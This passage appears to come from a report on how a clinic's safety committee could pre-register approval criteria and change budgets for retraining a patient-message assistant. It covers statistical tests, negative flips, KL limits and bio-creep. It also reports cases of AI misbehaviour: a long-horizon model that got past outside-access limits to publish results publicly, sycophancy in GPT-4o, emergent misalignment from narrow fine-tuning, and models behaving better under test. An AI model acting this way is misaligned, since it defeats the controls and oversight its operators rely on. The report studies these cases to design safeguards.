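| Medical errors in replies | Replies from both versions to 1,000 messages, checked by doctors | The share with an error rises by less than 2 points |
| Missed urgent messages in each of three groups: patients over 75, messages in Spanish, messages that express distress | 600 urgent messages per group, sorted by the candidate | The candidate misses fewer than 7 per cent in every group |

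The candidate has to meet every condition, so a large gain in clarity can't make up for extra missed messages. Without the limit on routine messages, a model could avoid missing anything by marking every message urgent. The limit on medical errors and the group of distressed patients are included because warmer models made more errors in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, especially when a message expressed sadness.

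A rise of 1 percentage point would mean 200 missed urgent messages a month instead of 160. Doctors and patients can judge better than statisticians whether clearer replies are worth that risk. With a margin of zero, a candidate that sorted exactly as well as the incumbent could pass only by luck.

Both versions sort the same 2,000 urgent messages. Let $n$ be 2,000, $b$ the number that only the candidate misses, and $c$ the number that only the incumbent misses. The measured rise is $(b-c)/n$, and the committee compares its margin with an upper bound that allows for chance:

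$$U = \frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The factor 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent. If the true rise were exactly 1 point, the candidate would pass about one time in twenty.

The incumbent should miss about 80 of the 2,000 messages. Suppose the candidate catches 16 of those 80 but misses 24 that the incumbent caught, for a total of 88 misses. The miss rate rises by 0.4 points and $U$ is 0.92, so the candidate passes. If it had missed 28 that the incumbent caught, the rise would be 0.6 points and $U$ about 1.15, so it would fail even though the rise is less than 1 point. A candidate with 88 misses could also fail if it caught 56 messages that the incumbent missed and missed 64 that the incumbent caught. $U$ would then be 1.30, because chance can account for more of the difference between two versions when they disagree more often.

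The size of the test matters as much as the margin. In a test of 500 messages with the same rate of disagreement as in the passing example, a candidate would fail even if it missed the same number of messages as the incumbent. A team that discovered this after training would have a strong reason to ask for a wider margin.

Nurses have to find the 2,000 urgent messages by reading a random sample of all messages. The assistant's urgent queue won't work because it leaves out every urgent message the incumbent missed, so the incumbent would get a perfect score and the candidate could at best equal it. Since 2 per cent of messages are urgent, the nurses would need to read about 100,000, which takes roughly 280 hours at ten seconds each. The same reading would supply the routine messages. The clinics should account for this time before they approve the project, because a committee that learns of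 it later may settle for a smaller test.

A group that sends a tenth of the messages would supply only 200 of the 2,000. If the candidate missed 8 of those, or 4 per cent, its true miss rate in the group could still be about 7 per cent. The record therefore uses larger samples and a looser limit for the groups. With 600 messages, a candidate can miss up to 31 and still pass. Each added group also gives the candidate another chance to fail by bad luck. A candidate with a true miss rate of 4 per cent in each of the three groups would fail at least one of these tests nearly one time in five.

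### Who holds the tests, and what happens when the plan goes wrong

The team that trains the model shouldn't hold the test messages, because it might train on them or adjust the model to suit them. The clinics could give the messages to their quality office, which would run both versions and report only whether the candidate met each condition. Even then, the test becomes less reliable if the team keeps submitting new candidates, because it can use the results to adjust the model. The team can use a separate set of messages for its own experiments as often as it likes.

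Work rarely goes exactly as planned. Nosek and colleagues imagine a psychologist who plans to study 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep. She can write down the change and carry on if she hasn't seen the results. Even if she has seen them, reporting the change at least lets others judge whether the change influenced her conclusion.

*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a stricter practice. Before taking any measurement, the researchers archive a file of criteria together with its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. They also write down in advance the conclusion they will draw from each possible result, including failure. They never lower a threshold, and they archive any amendment before producing the data it applies to. They reported that the models they tested failed all three of the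 first criteria.

The record also needs a rule for unfinished tests. If a test breaks on the day of release, a team in a hurry could go ahead because no result was bad. The release procedure in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) counts an unmeasured check as failed.

Errors in the test itself are harder to handle. Suppose the candidate fails, and the team then notices that 30 of the 2,000 messages labelled "urgent" were really routine. Removing them could turn the failure into a pass. The record could require two nurses from outside the team to check the labels of the whole set, without knowing which messages either version missed. If their corrections changed the result, the quality office would test again on fresh messages. For each deviation, the office should record the date, the change, who asked for it and which results that person had already seen.

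### Contracts for a model that someone else updates

If the clinics rent their model, they can't approve the supplier's training, but they can set the conditions for continuing to use the updated model. Chishti and colleagues call these conditions production contracts. The customer writes down the behaviour its application depends on, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and checks each group separately. If any group scores below its threshold, the customer holds back the new version and reviews it, even if the average score is high.

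Their example is an assistant that writes code for business software. In one group of tests, more than 95 per cent of its database code must pass. In another, every output must follow the required data format, because another program will read it. The last group is security checks, where the contract allows no violations.

To test this in practice, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts in three groups (login functions, checks on incoming data, and structured output) and gave them to seven of Anthropic's Claude models. They ran each prompt by hand three to five times through the public web interface. The login and database functions stayed largely stable across models, while structured output changed more. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its answers in data the prompt had not requested. A single score for correct code could have hidden these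 changes, any of which might break a program that reads the output.

One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect that the supplier had changed something. But they also saw answers to the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure could have been chance. They couldn't determine which because the web interface didn't show an exact version number.

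They admit that they set their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough. The number of runs matters even when the threshold is zero, because a model that produced no security violations on 25 independent prompts could still have a true violation rate as high as 11 per cent. The trial shows that a customer can find such changes with modest effort, but not how many the 25 prompts missed.

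### The protocol for Tantular Cyber

Tantular Cyber is a program that searches source code for security holes on the user's own computer. Conventional scanners determine what it reports, and a small language model explains each finding in Indonesian. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) measured how well the model did this, then wrote a protocol for improving it.

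They had the model explain 40 findings three times each, and checked whether the explanations referred only to code it had been shown. 57 per cent of the explanations from Tantular's model did, compared with 95 per cent for another small model, Qwen3 8B. They later found they couldn't reproduce the published 57 per cent, because they hadn't kept the individual answers and had recorded the version of their own code only at the end of the run.

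In a separate comparison, a shorter prompt produced an apparent rise in the share from 56 to 72 per cent, but the check left out 8 of 80 explanations in which the model now referred to no code. When Ghifiardi and Rachman counted those as failures, the share was 65 per cent. The shorter prompt also spoiled the repair advice in 12 cases and improved it in none. They had decided beforehand that a change could lose at most one case on the repair-advice check, so they rejected the prompt. Without that rule, the apparent rise might have seemed a good reason to adopt it.

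They also found that the models had changed during a test. Ollama, which runs models on the user's computer, automatically converted two of them when it first loaded them. It answered the first requests with the old weight files and the rest with the new ones, although nobody had told it to switch. One of the new files was identical to Tantular's own weights, so its results matched those of the model it was supposed to be compared with. The researchers had recorded the versions only at the start, so their original report named the wrong files.

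For the next round, Ghifiardi and Rachman will freeze and hash the protocol before they test any candidate. The share of explanations that stick to the evidence must rise by at least an amount that an independent evaluator sets before seeing results. Explanations that cite nothing count as failures. The candidate must show no net loss on the safety checks, and the scanners' findings must not change. The team may not extend a test because the result is close, and must report an inconclusive result as inconclusive. If the measured gain is large enough but might be due to chance, the release board may offer the new version as an option but not as the default.

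The people or scripts that propose changes see only the development examples. Someone else runs the tests, the independent evaluator keeps the hidden examples, and the board decides on release. Ghifiardi and Rachman haven't run this protocol, and their baseline comes from 33 artificial test cases, so there is no evidence yet that the protocol produces better models.

The changed weight files show why an approval has to identify the exact version. An approval for "the Tantular model" would have covered whatever file was running. The candidate doesn't exist yet when the clinics' committee signs its record, so the record can contain only the incumbent's hash and the training method. After training and before the first test, the quality office adds a hash that covers the candidate and its prompt and settings. After release, it checks that the running version has the same hash. *The Frontier Must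 Grow* includes such a check, and also has the running model answer up to eight test questions again to see whether its answers mostly match the earlier ones.

A customer who rents a model usually can't compute a hash of its files, because the supplier keeps them. The next best method is to check the version name, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) does. After every request, the researchers' program compares the version name the supplier returns with the expected one, and stops if they differ. This detects a change of version, but not a change the supplier makes to the model while keeping the same name.

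### Two failures that no test covered

OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model was sycophantic, a behaviour the company could have written a test for. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and research on users' emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

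The trial in which a small number of users liked the new version was poorly suited to finding the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the model's training rewards. A good trial result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked as intended. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the company, in its first explanation, said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

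OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to announce even small updates and their known limitations, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version first. It also promised to block a release over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial had gone well.

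A simple written criterion could have required the candidate to endorse users' false beliefs or rash plans no more often than the incumbent does.

In 2026, OpenAI designed a model to work alone for very long periods, and used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the model did things during limited internal use that the existing tests had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. It was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour getting past the limits on outside access and then published them on a public website, because the benchmark's instructions called for this.

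OpenAI's controls examined one action at a time, but a series of acceptable-looking actions could lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gave no figures for the replay, and nobody outside the company checked the result.

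The lesson for the clinics is to test the assistant under the conditions in which it will be used. If patients often send several messages in a row, testing it on single messages won't show whether the model detects that a fourth message makes the first one urgent.

### What fixed criteria miss

The July case supports an objection that applies to everything in the record: people can set criteria only for failures they have imagined. A team whose model has passed a long list of tests may also stop looking for other failures. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Even a well-chosen test can mislead, because a model that recognises it may behave better than it does in ordinary use.

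The committee can keep its criteria and still add open-ended testing, in which people use the candidate freely and look for anything odd. Findings from this testing can stop a release, but they can't excuse a failed criterion. Drug regulators treat favourable findings similarly. The FDA won't approve a drug that fails to show an effect on its primary endpoints, the outcomes that approval requires. It also says that researchers generally don't use exploratory endpoints, the lowest-ranked kind, to support definitive conclusions.

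The rule treats unexpected failures and unexpected strengths differently because they call for different amounts of evidence. If a tester finds the candidate telling a patient to stop taking insulin, that one reply is reason to hold the release, even if the plan did not cover it. If the candidate fails on missed messages but writes excellent summaries, the summaries are weak evidence for release, because the team may have examined many other qualities before finding one to praise.

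With GPT-4o, the rule would have let the expert testers delay the release because of their unease. But people often dislike a new version at first simply because it is different, and if every complaint could block an update, few updates would get through. Some delays also do harm, for example when the update fixes a dangerous fault.

The committee can limit that drawback by treating a complaint as a hypothesis to test. A nurse who thinks the new replies sound too reassuring writes down the concern and attaches a few examples. The quality office then has a week to collect fresh messages from worried patients, set a threshold, and compare the two versions. If the new version does no worse than the current one, the release goes ahead. If it does worse, the committee rejects it and adds the test to its next record.

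The committee shouldn't change the margin for the candidate that has just failed, even if the team argues that the replies are now so good that a result of 1.15 on missed messages shouldn't matter. The team may be right that the margin was too strict. The committee can discuss that and set a wider margin for the next candidate, which the quality office would test on messages that nobody on the team has seen.

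## Limiting how far behaviour may move

A candidate could meet all five conditions in the clinics' record and still change in a way nobody thought to test, so the approval also needs a change budget. To set one, the safety committee has to decide what to measure, how much change to allow, and which version to compare against.

### Counting changed outcomes

The simplest measure is $D$ from *RADE*, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. Researchers who study conventional classifiers call this predictive churn. Comparing the two versions' accuracy reveals little about churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example in which one model is right 90 per cent of the time and its replacement 91 per cent. If the replacement keeps every correct answer and corrects some errors, the two differ on 1 per cent of cases. If it corrects all the old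 errors but makes new ones elsewhere, they differ on 19 per cent.

A team can measure $D$ without knowing the right answers. The clinics could run both versions on a month's 200,000 messages and compare the queues. If 1,000 messages changed queue, $D$ would be 0.5 per cent, and nurses could read all 1,000 in about three hours at ten seconds each. Because there are only two queues, every changed message is either a corrected mistake or a new mistake. Reading them wouldn't find urgent messages that both versions miss, so the clinics would still need their labelled test set.

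Some of the difference may be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can treat the same message differently on two runs. The team should first run the current model twice on the same messages. If its results differ on 0.3 per cent of them, a candidate that differs from it on 0.4 per cent has hardly changed, and a limit of 0.2 per cent would reject even an unchanged model.

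### Negative flips

$D$ counts both corrections and new mistakes. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

The measure grew out of research on compatible updates. *RAGFlip* (2026) traces part of that history to 2020, when Srivastava and colleagues studied backward compatibility in machine-learning systems that keep changing. In the same year, Shen and colleagues trained new models whose internal representations stayed comparable with the old ones, so that nobody had to reprocess an existing search collection. Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in image recognition in 2021, and Xie and colleagues applied the measure to language models. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie's group treated an update as the problem of finding the best new model whose rate of negative flips is zero, or at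 most a set constant.

New mistakes can do more harm than old ones because people have adapted to the old ones. A nurse who knows that the assistant handles questions about blood thinners well may stop checking those replies, and so miss an error that an update introduces. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) argue in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that such new errors erode users' trust and make people and models less effective together.

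Suppose the incumbent gets the facts right in 90 per cent of its replies. The candidate corrects replies to 5 per cent of messages and introduces errors in replies to another 3 per cent. Accuracy rises by 2 points, to 92 per cent, so the candidate easily passes the record's test on medical errors. But 6,000 patients a month would receive a wrong answer where the incumbent would have given a right one. If $a$ is the share of corrected cases and $b$ the share of negative flips, then

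$$\text{change in accuracy} = a - b, \qquad \text{share that changed between right and wrong} = a + b$$

Here those figures are 2 and 8 per cent. The committee also has to choose a denominator. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.3 per cent here instead of 3.

Sheng and Lu looked for negative flips in releases of open language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In five updates, each within one family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but every update also made some previously correct answers wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of 500 short programming problems, the older versions solved 121 to 296, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of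 those. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these counts don't predict the rate for a larger commercial model.

An update can cause negative flips without changing the language model. *RAGFlip* measures them when a team replaces the retriever, the component that finds documents for a model to use in its answer. The clinics should therefore apply the same budget if they change how the assistant looks up medical information.

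### Distance between probabilities

Both measures so far depend on the answer that a version happened to give. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and these probabilities can shift before any answer in a test changes. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the shift. If $\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the new version writes reply $y$ to message $x$, then

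$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

A team averages this over many messages and gives the result in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This average, the divergence, measures how much evidence a typical reply from the new version gives a reader who is trying to work out which version wrote it. At 0.02 nats per reply, the reader would need about 150 replies to move from even odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the new version. A customer who rents a model often can't calculate the divergence, because the supplier may not reveal the probabilities.

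Developers often restrain reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty, which is subtracted from the reward and grows as the model moves away from a reference version. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found that a fixed penalty was hard to tune. Once their model discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning at all. They replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the total divergence.

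Researchers disagree about how well this distance predicts side effects. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's divergence from its starting point, measured only on the new task, reliably predicted how much of its earlier abilities it forgot. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit as an $R^2$ of 0.96, so the distance accounted for nearly all the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets (an $R^2$ of about 0.27), and a larger distance did not always mean more forgetting. It also notes that *RL's Razor* relied mostly on synthetic tasks, although *Retaining by Doing* itself used just 100 examples to estimate the distance. Sheng and Lu found that KL most often helped to predict flips on individual questions in programming and harder mathematics, and that no signal worked best everywhere.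 A large divergence is a good reason to examine a candidate more closely, but a small one is weak evidence that the update had no side effects.

### Why a small average can hide a rare harm

Suppose the committee limits KL(new, old) to 0.02 nats per reply. That seems strict, since it would let the model raise a choice it makes half the time to only about 60 per cent. Now take a harmful reply, such as advice to double a dose, with probability $q$ under the old version and $p$ under the new one. The smallest divergence that allows this change is

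$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If $q$ is one in a million, the expression reaches 0.02 when $p$ is about 0.0029. The incumbent would write the harmful reply about once every five months, while the candidate could write it about 570 times a month and stay within budget. The reply becomes nearly 3,000 times as likely but is still rare, so it adds little to the average.

A stricter limit would block almost all useful retraining. To keep the probability of the harmful reply below one in 100,000, the committee would have to set the budget at 0.000014 nats. An update could then shift a 50–50 choice by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

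The limit is also an average over messages. If all the movement fell on the 1 per cent of messages that concern one drug, the model's behaviour could move by 2 nats on each of them, and the share that receive the harmful reply could rise to about 18 per cent.

Mistakes about units or direction would weaken the limit further. If the team wrote 0.02 nats per token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step) on the form instead of 0.02 nats per reply, a 200-token reply would have a limit of 4 nats, enough for the one-in-a-million reply to appear about a third of the time. If the team swapped the two versions and calculated KL(old, new), a limit of 0.02 nats per reply would allow the harmful reply to appear 2 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL(new, old) partly because limiting it keeps any output that was impossible under the old version impossible under the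 new one.

Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's answers sounded positive. They allowed it a modest total divergence from the original model, either 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the model learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, silence was a likely continuation of the conversation, so it added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it judged the original model's teaching better 89 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues recommend considering total divergence rather than divergence per token, because one early departure can change everything that follows.

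A committee that wants to limit a rare harm therefore has to test for that harm directly. Finding none is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent replies contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the rule of three, an upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the record, doctors check the candidate's replies to 1,000 messages. If they find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 600 replies a month. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require 300,000 replies without a failure, which is six weeks of the clinics' messages and more than doctors can read. They would probably find failures faster by writing messages designed to provoke dangerous advice, but those messages wouldn't be a random sample, so the rule of three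 couldn't be used to bound the rate for ordinary patients.

### How far narrow training can spread

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears well outside the subject of the training, as in the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues. They found such behaviour in 20 per cent of answers to eight questions they had picked for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

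*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the effect wasn't specific to code. The team generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

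Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples in the training data. Some misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only when three quarters of the code was bad. They also tracked an internal feature, a pattern of network activity that they associated with toxic characters. This activity increased when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, even though tests still found no misalignment. A model could therefore pass those tests even though training had changed it.

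Later results vary widely with the model and the data:

- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.
- Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but with insecure code it appeared consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.
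- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that documents written by people, including stories about villains, did not reliably cause it. Artificial questions and answers based on the same material did.

A low rate of misaligned answers needs to be compared with a baseline. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that models trained on harmless data still gave 4.5 to 5.9 per cent misaligned answers. A rate of 4 per cent after training on insecure code may therefore have little to do with the code being insecure. The researchers can check this by training a second copy of the original model on good answers to the same questions.

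Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. A team with a change budget could likewise save the model at intervals and keep the latest copy within the budget. It would then have to test that copy on fresh data.

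### Separate budgets for separate behaviours

A limit on the total change in behaviour can let through damage to alignment. In an analysis by Arnold and Lörch, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, changes in alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total shift in behaviour. A limit loose enough to allow a new writing style would barely restrict them.

The damage also takes different forms. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. This is why Domingues and colleagues score each kind of behaviour separately, using about 400 test items for each. They compare every model with its own starting point, leave out questions about the training topic, and check whether the model has simply become less capable. They don't report a rate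 for any behaviour with fewer than 100 items remaining.

*RADE* similarly sets a maximum probability for each severe harm, and a system that exceeds it can't compensate with better performance elsewhere. The limit has to hold within each affected group as well as on average. *RADE* also recommends that the operator not set these limits alone, because looser limits make its own system look more acceptable.

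For the patient-message assistant, the committee might set these budgets, all measured against the incumbent except the last:

| Behaviour | Measure | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of replies | None | No limit, because the update is meant to change it |
| Choice of queue | $D$ on a month of messages | 0.5 per cent; nurses read every changed message |
| Facts in replies | Negative flips among replies that were right | 1 per cent |
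| Dangerous advice | Failures in 3,000 replies to a random sample of messages | None, which puts the rate below 0.1 per cent |

The example candidate with 6,000 newly wrong replies would exceed the third budget, even though it is more accurate than the incumbent. The committee might prefer to weight newly wrong replies by severity, since a wrong opening time matters less than a wrong dose.

### Measuring from the last version or a fixed one

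A limit on each update doesn't necessarily limit the total change over a series of updates. With $D$, the total at least has a predictable maximum. If no update changes more than 0.5 per cent of outcomes on a fixed set of messages, twelve updates can change at most 6 per cent.

KL divergence has no such guarantee because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct distance can't exceed the sum of the steps. In the earlier calculation, one update of 0.02 nats could raise the probability of the harmful reply from one in a million to 0.29 per cent. A second update with the same limit could raise it to 1.9 per cent, and a third to about 5 per cent. After two updates, the model could be 0.17 nats from the original, more than four times the sum of the two steps.

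Measuring from a fixed reference version prevents this, but wanted changes use up the budget too. After a year of good updates, the assistant might have no room left for another. The committee can then adopt the current version as the new reference, provided it carefully reviews the total change since the old one. It can also set a smaller budget for each update, which would catch a sudden jump that still falls within the total. Neither budget accounts for errors in the tests, which can also accumulate over a series of accepted updates.

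### When a budget blocks improvement

The main objection to a change budget is that a model can't improve without changing. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested how much learning a KL penalty prevents. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on bad answers in four fields, then measured its misaligned answers to general questions and its bad answers in the field it was trained on.

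| Training data | Misaligned on general questions: no penalty → penalty | Bad answers in the field: no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 → 0.4% | 51.6 → 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3 → 2.2% | 22.7 → 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8 → 1.6% | 51.7 → 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3 → 2.0% | 16.8 → 6.6% |

The penalty removed about nine tenths of the unwanted spread, but the model also learned less from the training data. That was not a drawback here, because what the data trained it to do was harmful. To test whether the penalty also impedes useful learning, Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. The model solved between 30 and 38 per cent of such problems after ordinary training, but at most 1 per cent after training with the penalty.

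The penalty did less harm when the new task did not contradict what the model already did. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had barely seen, the penalty raised the score from 41.6 to 44.6 per cent, and it helped again when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with a different small model, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 87.7 per cent with the penalty. Those figures are averages over three runs, but the test had only 100 problems, so the drop may be due to chance.

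A similar conflict can arise when a classifier gains a new category. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting the old categories can leave the model worse at recognising the new one. If the clinics added a third queue for messages that need a same-day answer, many messages would have to move, so a budget designed for two queues would make little sense.

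Kaczér and colleagues got better results by adding training examples than by penalising all movement. They mixed in 5 per cent ordinary, helpful conversations, choosing those to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. This reduced misalignment by 94 per cent on average, and the model could still learn the swapped symbols. The clinics could take a comparable step by including correctly sorted messages when they train the assistant to write clearer replies.

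Another option is to keep the old version for requests where the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. The old model got some of these wrong that the new one would have got right, so only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The clinics would also have to pay to run two models.

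The record should specify in advance what happens when a candidate exceeds each budget. Too many dangerous replies should block the release, but too many messages assigned to a different queue should only trigger a review, since the nurses may find that most of those messages are urgent ones the incumbent missed.

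## Deciding on a long series of updates

The clinics plan to retrain the assistant every three months, so the safety committee will judge twenty candidates in five years. Under the committee's record, a candidate that raises missed urgent messages by exactly the margin has a 5 per cent chance of passing. That is reasonable for one decision, but over twenty decisions a bad candidate is more likely to pass by chance at some point, and small losses that the margin allows can add up.

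### How a sound rule fails when repeated

Suppose the incumbent and a candidate sort 60 of the 2,000 urgent test messages differently, or 3 per cent. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{60}}{2000} \approx 0.39 \text{ percentage points}$$

At the record's 95 per cent confidence, a candidate passes only if its measured rise in misses is below about 0.36 points. A candidate that sorts exactly as well as the incumbent passes 83 per cent of the time, and one that is truly 0.5 points worse passes about 36 per cent of the time. The test is working as intended, because the committee accepted losses of less than 1 point.

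Losses can accumulate when each accepted candidate becomes the incumbent with which the team compares the next one. If the team accepts ten candidates that are each 0.5 percentage points worse than the incumbent, the share of urgent messages missed rises from 4 to 9 per cent, or from 160 to 360 a month. On average, the team would have to submit about 28 such candidates for ten to be accepted. That would take seven years with quarterly retraining, but only about half a year with weekly submissions.

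Whether the sorting steadily declines depends on the candidates. If half of them were 0.5 points better than the incumbent and half were 0.5 points worse, the test would pass 99 per cent of the better ones and 36 per cent of the worse ones, so the sorting would improve over time. A steady decline requires candidates that are worse on average, which is plausible when a team trains for something else, such as clearer replies, and nothing in the training rewards good sorting.

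An update that should fail can also pass by chance. If twenty candidates are each exactly 1 point worse than the version they would replace, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent, if the tests are independent. The committee would have no reason to doubt such a pass.

### Bio-creep in simulated devices

One trial may show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and another that drug C is not much worse than drug B. After several such trials, the newest drug may be far worse than the first. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argued that the risk is greater for software because companies can change it quickly and cheaply. They were responding to the FDA's 2019 discussion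 paper, which asked for a change protocol but didn't specify a design.

One study treated approval as online hypothesis testing, in which someone must decide on each proposed update without knowing what will come next. An update is acceptable if it is better than a reference version on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. The study then simulated several approval policies for a diagnostic program, measuring sensitivity and specificity with a margin of 5 points for each.

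One simulation was designed to provoke bio-creep. Each candidate was 2.5 percentage points worse than the current version on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles from one candidate to the next. Every candidate was acceptable as a replacement for the current version, but approving two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each candidate only with the latest version approved about nine updates in 200 rounds. Sensitivity fell from 78.8 to 71.5 per cent, and specificity from 78.7 to 71.9 per cent.

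Feng and colleagues designed two policies to prevent this. One, called BAC for "bad approval count", requires a candidate to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. It compares the candidate with each version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Because one failure rejects the candidate, each comparison can use the same error level without increasing the overall risk.

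BAC also has an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals over a series of tests. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Testing a new candidate uses part of the budget, and the policy recovers that part once the test is more than 15 rounds old. If the budget had to last forever, later tests would have so little left that almost nothing could pass.

The other policy, BABR, suits a company that can tolerate an occasional bad update if the product improves on average. It limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks, which are versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark therefore allows for more bad approvals. Feng and colleagues didn't set the limit relative to the number of approvals, because a company could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

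In the simulation with worsening candidates, both policies approved only about one update, and sensitivity ended at almost 78 per cent. When the simulated company instead retrained a model on a growing set of patients, the same caution kept older, weaker versions in use for longer. All the updating policies eventually reached a sensitivity of about 95 per cent, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5 per cent under BAC and BABR, compared with 92.2 per cent when the company adopted every update immediately.

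These results assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing with time, BAC approved updates that looked good only briefly, and average sensitivity was 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent if the model had never been updated. An approval rule that works well in a stable clinic can therefore fail when the data drift.

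Feng and colleagues acknowledged that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of good updates. As a possible solution, they suggested that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between. A research project on the same problem, the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, began in December 2020 with Feng as a collaborator.

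### Which version to compare with

Another simulation shows why a comparison with the first version isn't enough. The candidates improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better.

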